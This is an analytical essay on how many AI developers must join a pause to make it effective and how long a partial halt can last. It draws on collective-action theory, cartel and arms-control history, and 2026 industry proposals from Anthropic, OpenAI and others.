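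| Parties | Each other party certain to pause | Each 99% likely to pause | Each 90% likely to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 20 | 10% | 12% | 38% |

Better verification helps most in the largest group. It would make an agreement among twenty developers almost as easy to enter as one among three, provided that all twenty thought a catastrophe likely enough to want an agreement.

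In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that is certain its nineteen rivals will hold back can still gain the most by racing. Confidence in the others is not enough without a reason to hold back, such as the threat of retaliation or a fine, or a payment for complying. Inspections still help by shortening the time a breach goes unanswered, but only if somebody responds to what the inspectors find.

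The parties may have different incentives because they judge the danger differently. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of thinking that the danger is above the crossover, the chance that all of them think so is 51 per cent with three parties, 33 per cent with five and about 1 per cent with twenty. A large agreement would therefore probably need both verification, for parties that fear a race, and penalties or payments, for those that don't.

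### Why large groups are harder to organise

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are worse than small ones at providing shared benefits for their members. In a large group, each member receives a smaller share of the benefit, others are less likely to notice whether any one member contributes, and organising the group costs more. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay the whole cost alone. Suppose a safety test costs 15 to develop and is worth 60 to the industry, split equally. With three developers, each gets 20, so any one of them would pay for the test alone. With five, each gets 12, and with twenty, each gets 3, so none of them would pay for it alone.

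This depends on the total benefit being fixed. If the test were worth 20 to every developer however many there were, one developer among twenty would still be willing to pay for it. Group size also matters less when one member is much larger than the rest, because that member may provide the benefit for everybody. A halt is harder to provide than a test, since one developer's restraint does not stop the others.

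In 1985, the journal *World Politics* published several essays on how states cooperate without a government above them. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, Kenneth Oye argued that having more players makes common interests harder to identify, defection more likely, and punishing defectors less practical. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that for punishment to work, the others must be able to identify the defector, direct retaliation at it, and have enough reason to retaliate even though doing so hurts them too.

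If two developers have an agreement and one breaks it, the other knows who did it, and racing again punishes only the cheater. With twenty, racing again also harms the eighteen others that complied, and each of them would prefer somebody else to do the punishing. A narrower penalty, such as cutting off the cheater's chip supply, would avoid harming the rest but needs an organisation or a supplier willing to apply it. Oye also suggested splitting a large negotiation into smaller ones to reduce the number of players. That works better for trade, where two countries can lower tariffs on each other's goods, than for a halt, where an agreement between two developers leaves the others free to continue.

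### How small a group can be enough

Duncan Snidal's *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) disputed the idea that international cooperation requires one dominant state. A group of states can be better off cooperating even if no other state contributes, and Snidal argued that several middle-sized states could form such a group after a dominant state declined.

Suppose that each developer that slows down loses 3 points and gives every developer, including itself, 1 point. If four developers slow down, each gains 4 and loses 3, so all four are better off than if nobody had slowed. Four are enough whether the field has five developers or twenty, but a field of three has too few for slowing down to be worthwhile. MIRI, an AI safety research organisation, proposed an agreement of roughly this form, centred on a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement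 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Any one of the four would save 3 and lose only 1 by leaving, so the group lasts only if the others would respond. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines how large a treaty can be when the remaining members can respond to a departure only by doing less themselves. In Barrett's definition, a treaty is self-enforcing if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

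In one version that can be solved by hand, each country chooses how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and a country's cost is half the square of its own cut. A country outside the treaty counts only its own benefit, so it cuts 1 unit. In a treaty with *k* members, each member counts the benefit to all *k*, so it cuts *k* units.

If three of five countries join a treaty, the members cut 9 units in total and the two outsiders cut 2, so each member gets 11 and pays 4.5, leaving 6.5. If one member leaves, the other two cut only 2 units each and the three outsiders cut 1 each, for a total of 7. The country that left pays 0.5 and still keeps 6.5, so it gains nothing by leaving. In a treaty of four, each member keeps 9 but could get 10.5 by leaving, so the treaty shrinks back to three. Each additional outsider adds 1 to what a member keeps whether it stays or leaves,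 so the limit is three members however many countries there are.

| Countries | Members of the largest stable treaty | Share of the possible gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 45% |
| 20 | 3 | 3% |

Barrett found that, under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a treaty can have many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve alone. The limit of three members is a prediction for agreements whose members cannot impose trade sanctions on outsiders or deny them technology, and an AI agreement might do both.

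Reinhard Selten (1973), in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, found a limit of four by similar reasoning, although firms in his model cannot break the agreement. Each firm first decides whether to take part. Those that do can set binding limits on their own output, and then all the firms sell. If every firm joins, they share a total profit of 1/4, so each makes 1/(4*n*). If one stays out while the rest restrict their output, it sells as much as it likes at the higher price and makes 1/16. Joining is therefore at least as profitable as staying out only if there are four firms or fewer. With twenty firms, a firm would make five times as much by staying out of an otherwise complete cartel as by joining it.

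The probability that a cartel forms in Selten's solution is 100 per cent for two, three or four firms, 22 per cent for five and about 1 per cent for six. With ten or more firms, it is below 0.01 per cent. With five firms, each joins with a probability of 53 per cent, and most cartels that form have four members and one outsider. If the firms fixed these roles in advance, the four members would make slightly more than they expect to make otherwise, and the outsider would make twice as much as each member. All five would therefore accept such an arrangement, but each would prefer to be the outsider. Selten expected the dividing line between few and many to move with costs and demand, so five has no special importance for AI.

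### When additional parties make a deal easier

Having more parties can also make agreement easier when states care about their position relative to each other. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its rival would gain more. Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this concern is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two rivals but weakens quickly as the number of states grows.

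Suppose a state judges a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states, and a deal would bring it 2 and its partner 5. If they are the only two states, the deal scores 2 − 5 = −3. With three states, the others gain 2.5 on average, so the score is −0.5. The score rises to +0.75 with five states and about +1.7 with twenty. The partner's larger gain matters less when the partner is only one of several rivals, and both partners move ahead of the states outside the deal.

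A larger field is most likely to help with deals among only some of the parties, such as an exchange of safety research between two companies. If every developer joined a halt on equal terms, nobody's relative position would change, whether there were three or twenty. A larger field doesn't remove the temptation to cheat either, because a developer that races while the others hold back moves ahead of them all. And if the governments of the United States and China make the decisions for their developers, there are again only two parties, which is the case where relative gains matter most.

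### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested how the number of competitors matters in experiments where volunteers play firms. In the most common version, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn the most in total if they all restrict output, but each can then earn more by producing more. Huck, Normann and Oechssler ran this game with two, three, four and five firms under otherwise similar conditions in *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2001; journal version 2004). Pairs restricted output to some extent. Groups of three produced about as much as the one-off Nash equilibrium predicts. Groups of four or five never restricted output, and typically produced at least as much as that prediction.

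Their limit is lower than Selten's, probably because the firms could not make binding agreements. Groups of four may also need longer to learn. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested the second explanation by letting firms play for 1,200 periods. Pairs gradually learned to restrict output, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently. On average, the four-firm markets kept producing more than the equilibrium amount.

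Other results are similar, with some exceptions. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes an experiment by Fonseca and colleagues in which firms restricted output more in groups of four than in groups of six, and most in pairs. It also describes one by Waichman and colleagues in which pairs restricted output more than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among the managers who took part. Both results come from sessions in which the players could not communicate.

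John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested an assurance game with many players in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In each round, every player chose a number from 1 to 7, representing effort. A player received a fixed 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone chose, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

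In every group of 14 to 16 players, the lowest choice soon fell to 1, although everyone would have been better off if all had chosen 7. Most pairs that stayed together reached 7. The players had no reason to cheat, because nobody gained by choosing a lower number than everyone else. In a large group, the possibility that someone would be cautious was enough to bring the choices down.

Large groups can coordinate better if they start small. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, began with small groups, which coordinate more easily, and gradually added players who knew how the earlier rounds had gone. This produced large groups that coordinated well, which no group that started large had done. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players leave their groups and merge with others.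 Small groups formed around a norm of full effort, and in most of the communities these grew into large groups with efficient results. An AI agreement could grow the same way if its first members kept to it and showed later entrants that they had. The laboratory groups, however, did not face an outsider that was getting ahead while they grew.

Communication considerably weakens the effect of the number of parties. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann compared price-setting groups of two, four, six and eight firms that could or could not talk. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, but most in the middle-sized ones, and pairs often colluded without it. Firms that had talked kept their prices high even after they lost the chat. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) found that in games like Van Huyck's, groups of nine moved quickly towards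 the best equilibrium when players could first send a message about what they intended to do.

Most of the groups of three or more that failed to cooperate in these experiments could not talk to one another, but AI developers and governments can. Companies are less free to do so than governments, since competition law usually bans explicit agreements between rivals. The volunteers also played for small sums, and none could win a prize that ended the game, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether talking would be enough when the temptation not to cooperate is large.

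### How real cartels end

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of cartels in many industries. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up in less than a year, others lasted five to ten years, and a few lasted decades. Cheating ended some of them, but entry by new firms and difficulty adjusting the agreement when conditions changed were bigger problems. Cartels that set up an organisation able to renegotiate terms and monitor members were more likely to survive.

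The evidence on the number of members is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow's later study of 81 international cartels found that the number of members had no significant effect on how long a cartel lasted. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because researchers mostly know about cartels that the authorities caught, and all of those had managed to form. If large groups rarely reach an agreement, the ones that do are probably unusual in some way that also helps them last, such as having an active trade association.

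The history of cartels suggests that newcomers and changes in rank deserve as much attention as cheating in an agreement among AI developers. The order of the leading developers changed several times in 2026, so an agreement that suited them in June might have seemed unfair to some by December.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could adjust for differences in position by giving a follower technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that accumulate discoveries, one of which will be a transformative AI that gives its discoverer a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. In the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

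In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers not to share its discoveries. They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when the prize is large and ordinary AI research is moderately profitable. If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the bargain fails at every gap, because a race no longer worries the leader enough to make it share. When ordinary research is unprofitable, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain.

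Paying the laggard in money would be simpler than sharing technology, but it can fail where sharing technology works. The gap widens while the laggard stands still, and eventually the laggard would be too far behind to threaten a race, so the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before then, so the leader might not offer a deal at all. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard keeps its ability to race. In some cases the bargain holds even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, mainly when accidents would do a lot of damage or transformative AI is a long way off.

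Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons, but several countries that could have built their own within a few years objected. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries are now able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Some historians doubt that the treaty was meant as such a bargain. The civilian help may also have worked against the treaty's aim, since some studies find that states receiving it were more likely to seek weapons. But one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

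The model has only two players. With more, a leader would have to share with several laggards at once, and each shared discovery would be worth less to it. If everyone who has a discovery splits its benefit equally, the leader keeps half after sharing with one laggard, a fifth with four and a twentieth with nineteen. The laggards would also be different distances behind, and a package that satisfied a laggard six months behind might not satisfy one a month behind.

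The treaty avoided this problem by making one bargain between two groups, the states with nuclear weapons and the states without them. A similar arrangement for AI would require the leading developers to agree among themselves first. In late 2026 three of them were within two months of each other, and in the Goldilocks case a rival that close would rather race than accept a bargain.

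## How long some developers can pause while others continue

A pause can do some good even if only some developers join it. If the most advanced developers stop while the others continue, nobody will have a more capable model until one of the others catches up. How long that takes depends on which developers have joined, so the leader's lead over the runner-up is usually a poor guide to the length of the pause.

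### The first outsider sets the limit

If the *k* most advanced developers pause and all the others keep their pace, the pause can last until the developer in place *k* + 1 catches up with the leader. That takes as long as this developer was behind when the pause began. The size of the lead determines this time only when the leader pauses alone, because the runner-up is then the first to catch up.

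The table compares a field of five developers, with lags of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 months, to a field of twenty developers spaced half a month apart.

| Developers that halt | Time bought in the field of five | Time bought in the field of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 7 months | 2 months |
| 14 | – | 7 months |
| 19 | – | 9.5 months |

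In the field of five, the fourth developer adds four months to the pause by joining, twice as much as the second and third add together. If the fifth also joins, no developer is left outside, and the pause can last as long as its members want.

A halt of a given length is possible only if the leader and every developer with a shorter lag join it. The near-peer count for a seven-month window is therefore the number of rivals the leader has to persuade to join a seven-month halt, which is three in the first field and thirteen in the second. Agreement is much harder to reach with thirteen rivals than with three, as it is with any large group.

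When several developers pause together, the one furthest behind is the first to be overtaken. If the top three of the five developers pause, the fourth passes the third after one month and reaches the leader's level after three. The third developer may therefore want to resume well before the three months are up. In the field of twenty, a developer outside the pause passes the last participant after only half a month, however many have joined.

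Slowing down gives the same total delay as stopping, spread over a longer time. Suppose the members go at half pace while an outsider seven months behind keeps going at full pace. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the outsider catches up after 14 months. By then the members have made seven months' progress, which puts them seven months behind where they would have been. If the members go at three-quarters pace instead, the outsider catches up after 28 months, the members make 21 months' progress, and the delay is again seven months.

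### Outsiders that learn from the leaders

Outsiders may slow down when the leaders pause, since many of them learn from the leaders' models. If an outsider's pace falls to a fraction *f* of what it was, the time it takes to catch up is its lag divided by *f*. At half pace, the four pauses in the field of five can last 2, 4, 6 and 14 months instead of 1, 2, 3 and 7. In the field of twenty, a seven-month pause then requires seven developers to take part instead of fourteen.

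Outsiders that depend less on the leaders will slow down less, so the nearest outsider is not always the first to catch up. One that is three months behind and drops to half pace needs six months, while one that is five months behind and keeps going at full pace needs five. Outsiders can also speed up, because customers, researchers and scarce chips may move to them from the developers that halt. One that is seven months behind and speeds up by a quarter catches up in 5.6 months.

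A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk estimates that China is now six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American lead. It calls this following "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another, rather than distillation, because copying models' outputs is only one of the ways Chinese developers gain from being second. They also benefit from cheaper data and proven methods, and can pick up ideas from published research or spying.

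The estimate builds on the Institute for Progress's figures, in which 16 times more compute is worth 13 months and distillation recovers half of that. Each of the four doublings in compute is therefore worth a little over three months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to Epoch AI's average gap of seven, which supports the method a little, but the distillation figure relies on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. The final range seems to leave out the author's two-month allowance for unreleased American models, since seven plus 6.5 is 13.5 months before adding it.

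A Chinese developer that needed 13 or 14 months to make seven months' progress would be moving at about half pace, so these figures imply that *f* is roughly one half. That is probably too low for the first months of a halt, because a follower could copy the leaders' existing models until it had nearly caught up. If it covered the first four months of the gap at full pace and the last three at half pace, it would catch up after ten months and then have nobody left to copy.

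ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can make up for their lack of chips with cleverer methods, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and American laboratories also adopt the efficient methods that Chinese ones publish. Distillation may already be getting harder, however. OpenAI says that outside testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time before its new safeguards and less than 1 per cent after them. If such safeguards last, Chinese developers will lose much of the benefit of following whether or not anyone halts, so a halt will slow them less than the estimate implies.

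Hiding a model's reasoning protects the leader less in software work, because a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's own machine has to show the customer each action, and a follower can check copied code by running it. ChinaTalk's author thinks software is where Chinese developers have gained most from following the leaders and are closest to the United States. AI could also speed up AI research through software work, so the average lag may overstate how much time a halt would provide where it matters most.

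The author considers two kinds of American restraint. The first limits what developers may use, such as compute or AI help with their own research, and would shorten the American lead without ending it. By the arithmetic above, halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months, and cutting it by three-quarters would shorten the lead by 6.5 months, almost the whole measured gap. In the second kind, laboratories keep building but wait longer to release their models. If drafting is worth six months and American laboratories delay release by an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap hardly changes. But a release delay doesn't slow the growth of capability, so it doesn't reduce dangers that arise inside the laboratories.

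The author concludes that the United States could regulate on its own, without an agreement with China. *America First*, by mtslive, similarly argues that Chinese developers may be racing to keep up and might not be able to take the lead if American progress slowed. Both arguments are about who would end up ahead. If the concern is what the most advanced AI might do, whoever builds it, a halt without China still delays that AI by only the first Chinese developer's lag divided by *f*.

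### The 1963 test ban

Nuclear testing is a historical example. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Many other countries joined, but France and China refused. France had exploded its first bomb in 1960, and China exploded its first in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing.

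The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could go ahead with the 1963 test ban treaty without France and China because both were far behind. The United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, while China first tested one in 1967 and France in 1968, so by that measure the closest country outside the treaty was about 15 years behind. The three also gave up little, because the treaty allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

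The main immediate benefit of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was less radioactive fallout, which depends on the total number of tests by all countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out more than 400 atmospheric tests before the treaty. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, but together they carried out fewer than 80 after it, so the treaty worked fairly well without them. A pause in AI development may depend more on everyone taking part. If the danger comes from the first system past some level of capability, the pause fails as soon as a single developer outside it reaches that level, however far behind that developer started.

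An earlier pause by the same three powers shows that a weak outsider can also unsettle the members. They stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and France began testing in February 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it cited the French tests as one reason. This was probably a pretext, since France's arsenal was far weaker than the Soviet one, but a pretext was easy to find because the pause was voluntary and an outsider was testing.

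The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance, because the two superpowers had failed to agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. Similarly, outsiders can see when an AI company releases a model, but not when it starts training one.

### What a halt would buy in late 2026

The table below applies the same rule to the lags in the late-2026 table. The first column of results uses public scores and assumes that every outsider keeps its pace. The second follows ChinaTalk more closely. It adds two months to each Chinese lag and assumes that Chinese developers move at half pace.

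| Who halts | Time bought, public scores | Time bought, if Chinese developers are further behind and slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | 0 to 1 month (OpenAI arrives) | 0 to 1 month (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 1 to 2 months (Google) | 1 to 2 months (Google) |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 3 months (Moonshot) | 6 months (Amazon and Meta) |
| These three, Meta and xAI | 3 months (Moonshot) | 6 months (Amazon) |
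| All American developers in the table | 3 months (Moonshot) | 10 months (Moonshot) |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and all Chinese developers | 6 months (Amazon and Meta) | 6 months (Amazon and Meta) |

On public scores, including Meta, xAI and Amazon would not lengthen an American pause, because Moonshot would catch up before any of them. If Chinese developers slow down, however, leaving Amazon out would shorten the pause by four months. Which developers need to take part therefore depends on how the others react and how far behind each one is. Those lags are uncertain, and the estimate for Meta dates from June. The table also ignores the possibility that American developers outside the pause learn from the leaders and would slow down too.

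ChinaTalk starts from a gap of seven months, which is the average since 2023. A halt beginning in December 2026 would instead start from the current gap, which for Moonshot is three months on public scores, or five with the two-month allowance. The table's best case for a halt by American developers alone is therefore 10 months, not 14.

### Pledges that depend on the lead

A developer that pauses alone stays ahead only until its lead runs out, so it may promise to pause only if the lead is long enough to make a difference. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on what safeguards its models need. The old version committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant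 lead over a competitor.

This makes sense for one company, since a leader that stops with a one-month lead mostly just lets the runner-up take its place. In Gan's model, restraint by one developer out of three achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. But if every developer adopted the same policy, a close field would never pause. If each developer in the field of five promised to stop once it had a three-month lead, all five would keep going because none has that lead, even though the first three could have paused together for three months.

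Other pledges depend on what rivals do. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported the company as saying that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, describes this as a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, and so "never has to be kept". The difference between "leading" and "every" matters because a three-month halt needs three of the five developers in the small field and six of the twenty in the large one. If the pledge required all twenty, a developer nine months behind could block the halt by refusing to join, even though it was too far behind to catch up in three months.

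Anthropic's November pause had no such condition. Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He said that no security incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if necessary.

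Six weeks is longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on public scores, and about as long as its lead over Google. The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than that, because the company did not stop work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, says that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and was moving more than 100 others. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Those models came from earlier work, so they are little evidence of whether Google responded to the delay. The delay's effect on the ranking will be clear only when Anthropic releases its next model.

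Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because the company told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The same post quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. This is rare evidence of how much of a lead a developer loses by waiting, though it is the company's own estimate and concerns a delayed release, not delayed pretraining.

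OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a time in September to work on safety and security. It says the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. With two rivals within two months of it, each of these companies can tolerate a pause of weeks but would risk its position by pausing for several months.

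### Who would have to join the 2026 proposals

Several proposals in 2026 tried to get around this limit by bringing in more developers.

| Proposal | Who would have to join | What it does about outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nobody yet; it asks the US government to support work on the tools | Calls for the work to be international |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Frontier companies in democracies, then governments, including China's | Export controls and talks with China |
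| White House Accord, September | Six companies, which signed voluntarily | Does not bind companies that did not sign |
| OpenAI's proposals, November | The developers of the most advanced models | Calls for shared standards, with no penalty for staying out |
| Amodei's second essay, November | American companies at or near the frontier, by law | Export controls |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement does not commit any company to anything. Its 1,171 signatories are employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They argue that the world lacks the means to slow down together, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

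*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators access like an employee's to check whether it kept its commitments, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for anyone else. Then frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

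Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. The second step alone is unlikely to provide that. Going by public scores, a one-year halt would have to include all ten developers in the late-2026 table, including the Chinese ones. If China is six to 12 months behind, the upper end of Amodei's estimate, an American halt would provide one to two years only if China's pace halved. Keeping American chips out of China would help slow it. thezvi reports that Amodei supports three bills on the subject, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They would work by lowering *f*, which doesn't require China's consent.

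Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures could help verify a later halt, but the signatories did not agree to slow down. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so in a halt it might help most by refusing to sell them to developers that hadn't joined. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon.

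There were no limits the following month either, but OpenAI made two proposals in late November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed defining how far is too far by *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of two means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more major new abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about two.

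OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to commit to common limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. They would also test one another's *safety cases*, documents that argue that a model is safe enough to use. He named no first limit or date (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*), and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed.

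Under a common limit, each developer stops when it reaches the limit, whereas in a halt everyone stops at once. In the field of five, the leader would reach the limit first and wait there. The next three developers would catch up within three months, leaving four tied for the lead. A developer that ignored the limit would still pass it after making up its own lag, so the first four gain seven months in either case. But the leader loses its lead under a common limit, while a halt preserves the order. Followers should therefore prefer the limit, and leaders should prefer the halt.

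The measure also has to mean the same thing for every developer. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. The first model's loss is 0.80 per token and the second's is 0.62, so the second appears to have gone far past Pachocki's window. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) makes this objection and says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Developers could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character, but they would also need to use the same test text.

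Perplexity reflects only pretraining. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scores almost the same as GPT-4, although it came out nearly three years later and was far more capable, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges many of these weaknesses and suggests using perplexity with other measurements. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought perplexity would still be a better basis for a limit than compute, since developers keep getting more out of the same compute.

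A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could rise as safety methods improve, and proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. They said shared standards are needed so that progress continues "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The proposal leaves open how many developers must accept the standards before a cautious one is safe from that disadvantage. Under the first-outsider rule, every developer that could reach the threshold while the others wait must accept them.

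On the same day, Amodei published his second essay, which relies on law instead of voluntary agreement. He had already written in September that regulating all American frontier companies was the most effective way to slow the pace, because it would include those unwilling to cooperate (quoted in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, The American Conservative). In the new essay, he asks Congress to regulate companies with models at or near the frontier. According to Mynavi News, these companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model and when they start using it internally, and the authorities could block training or release.

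The essay also proposes a speed limit. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version that exempts safety work. Suppose a leader builds a new model every four months, each model helps to build the next, and the wait adds its full length to the cycle. A 14-day wait would then slow the leader to about 90 per cent of its original pace, a 60-day wait to 67 per cent and a 90-day wait to 57 per cent. An outsider that started three months behind and kept to the leader's original pace would catch up once the waits had delayed the leader by three months, which would take about nine months under the 60-day rule and seven under the 90-day rule. The slowdown would be smaller if other work filled part of the wait.

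Any such law has to pass first, and Do Rosario reported that the Democrats' midterm victories could bring new efforts to regulate AI, while President Donald Trump has opposed broad restrictions. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the United States has a larger margin than Amodei allows, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone relevant.

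### Whether the rules protect the companies that propose them

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, rejected the September proposal in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. In his view, they were asking for rules that would let them form a cartel and police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". He added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

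His first argument depends on how far behind the third developer is. On the June scores, Google was just over four months behind, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have halted together for about that long before Google caught up. By December, Google was one or two months behind. The two companies could still slow down alone, but Google would soon pass them, so Sacks's argument grew weaker over the autumn.

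The complaint that regulation favours incumbents is harder to dismiss. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb but start-ups cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $20 billion and 40 per cent if it were $50 million. China's leaders made a similar complaint in 1963, when they denounced the test ban as an attempt by three nuclear powers to keep their monopoly.

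In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would classify any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed thresholds, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies can cross the same line each year, whether or not they are any closer to the leader.

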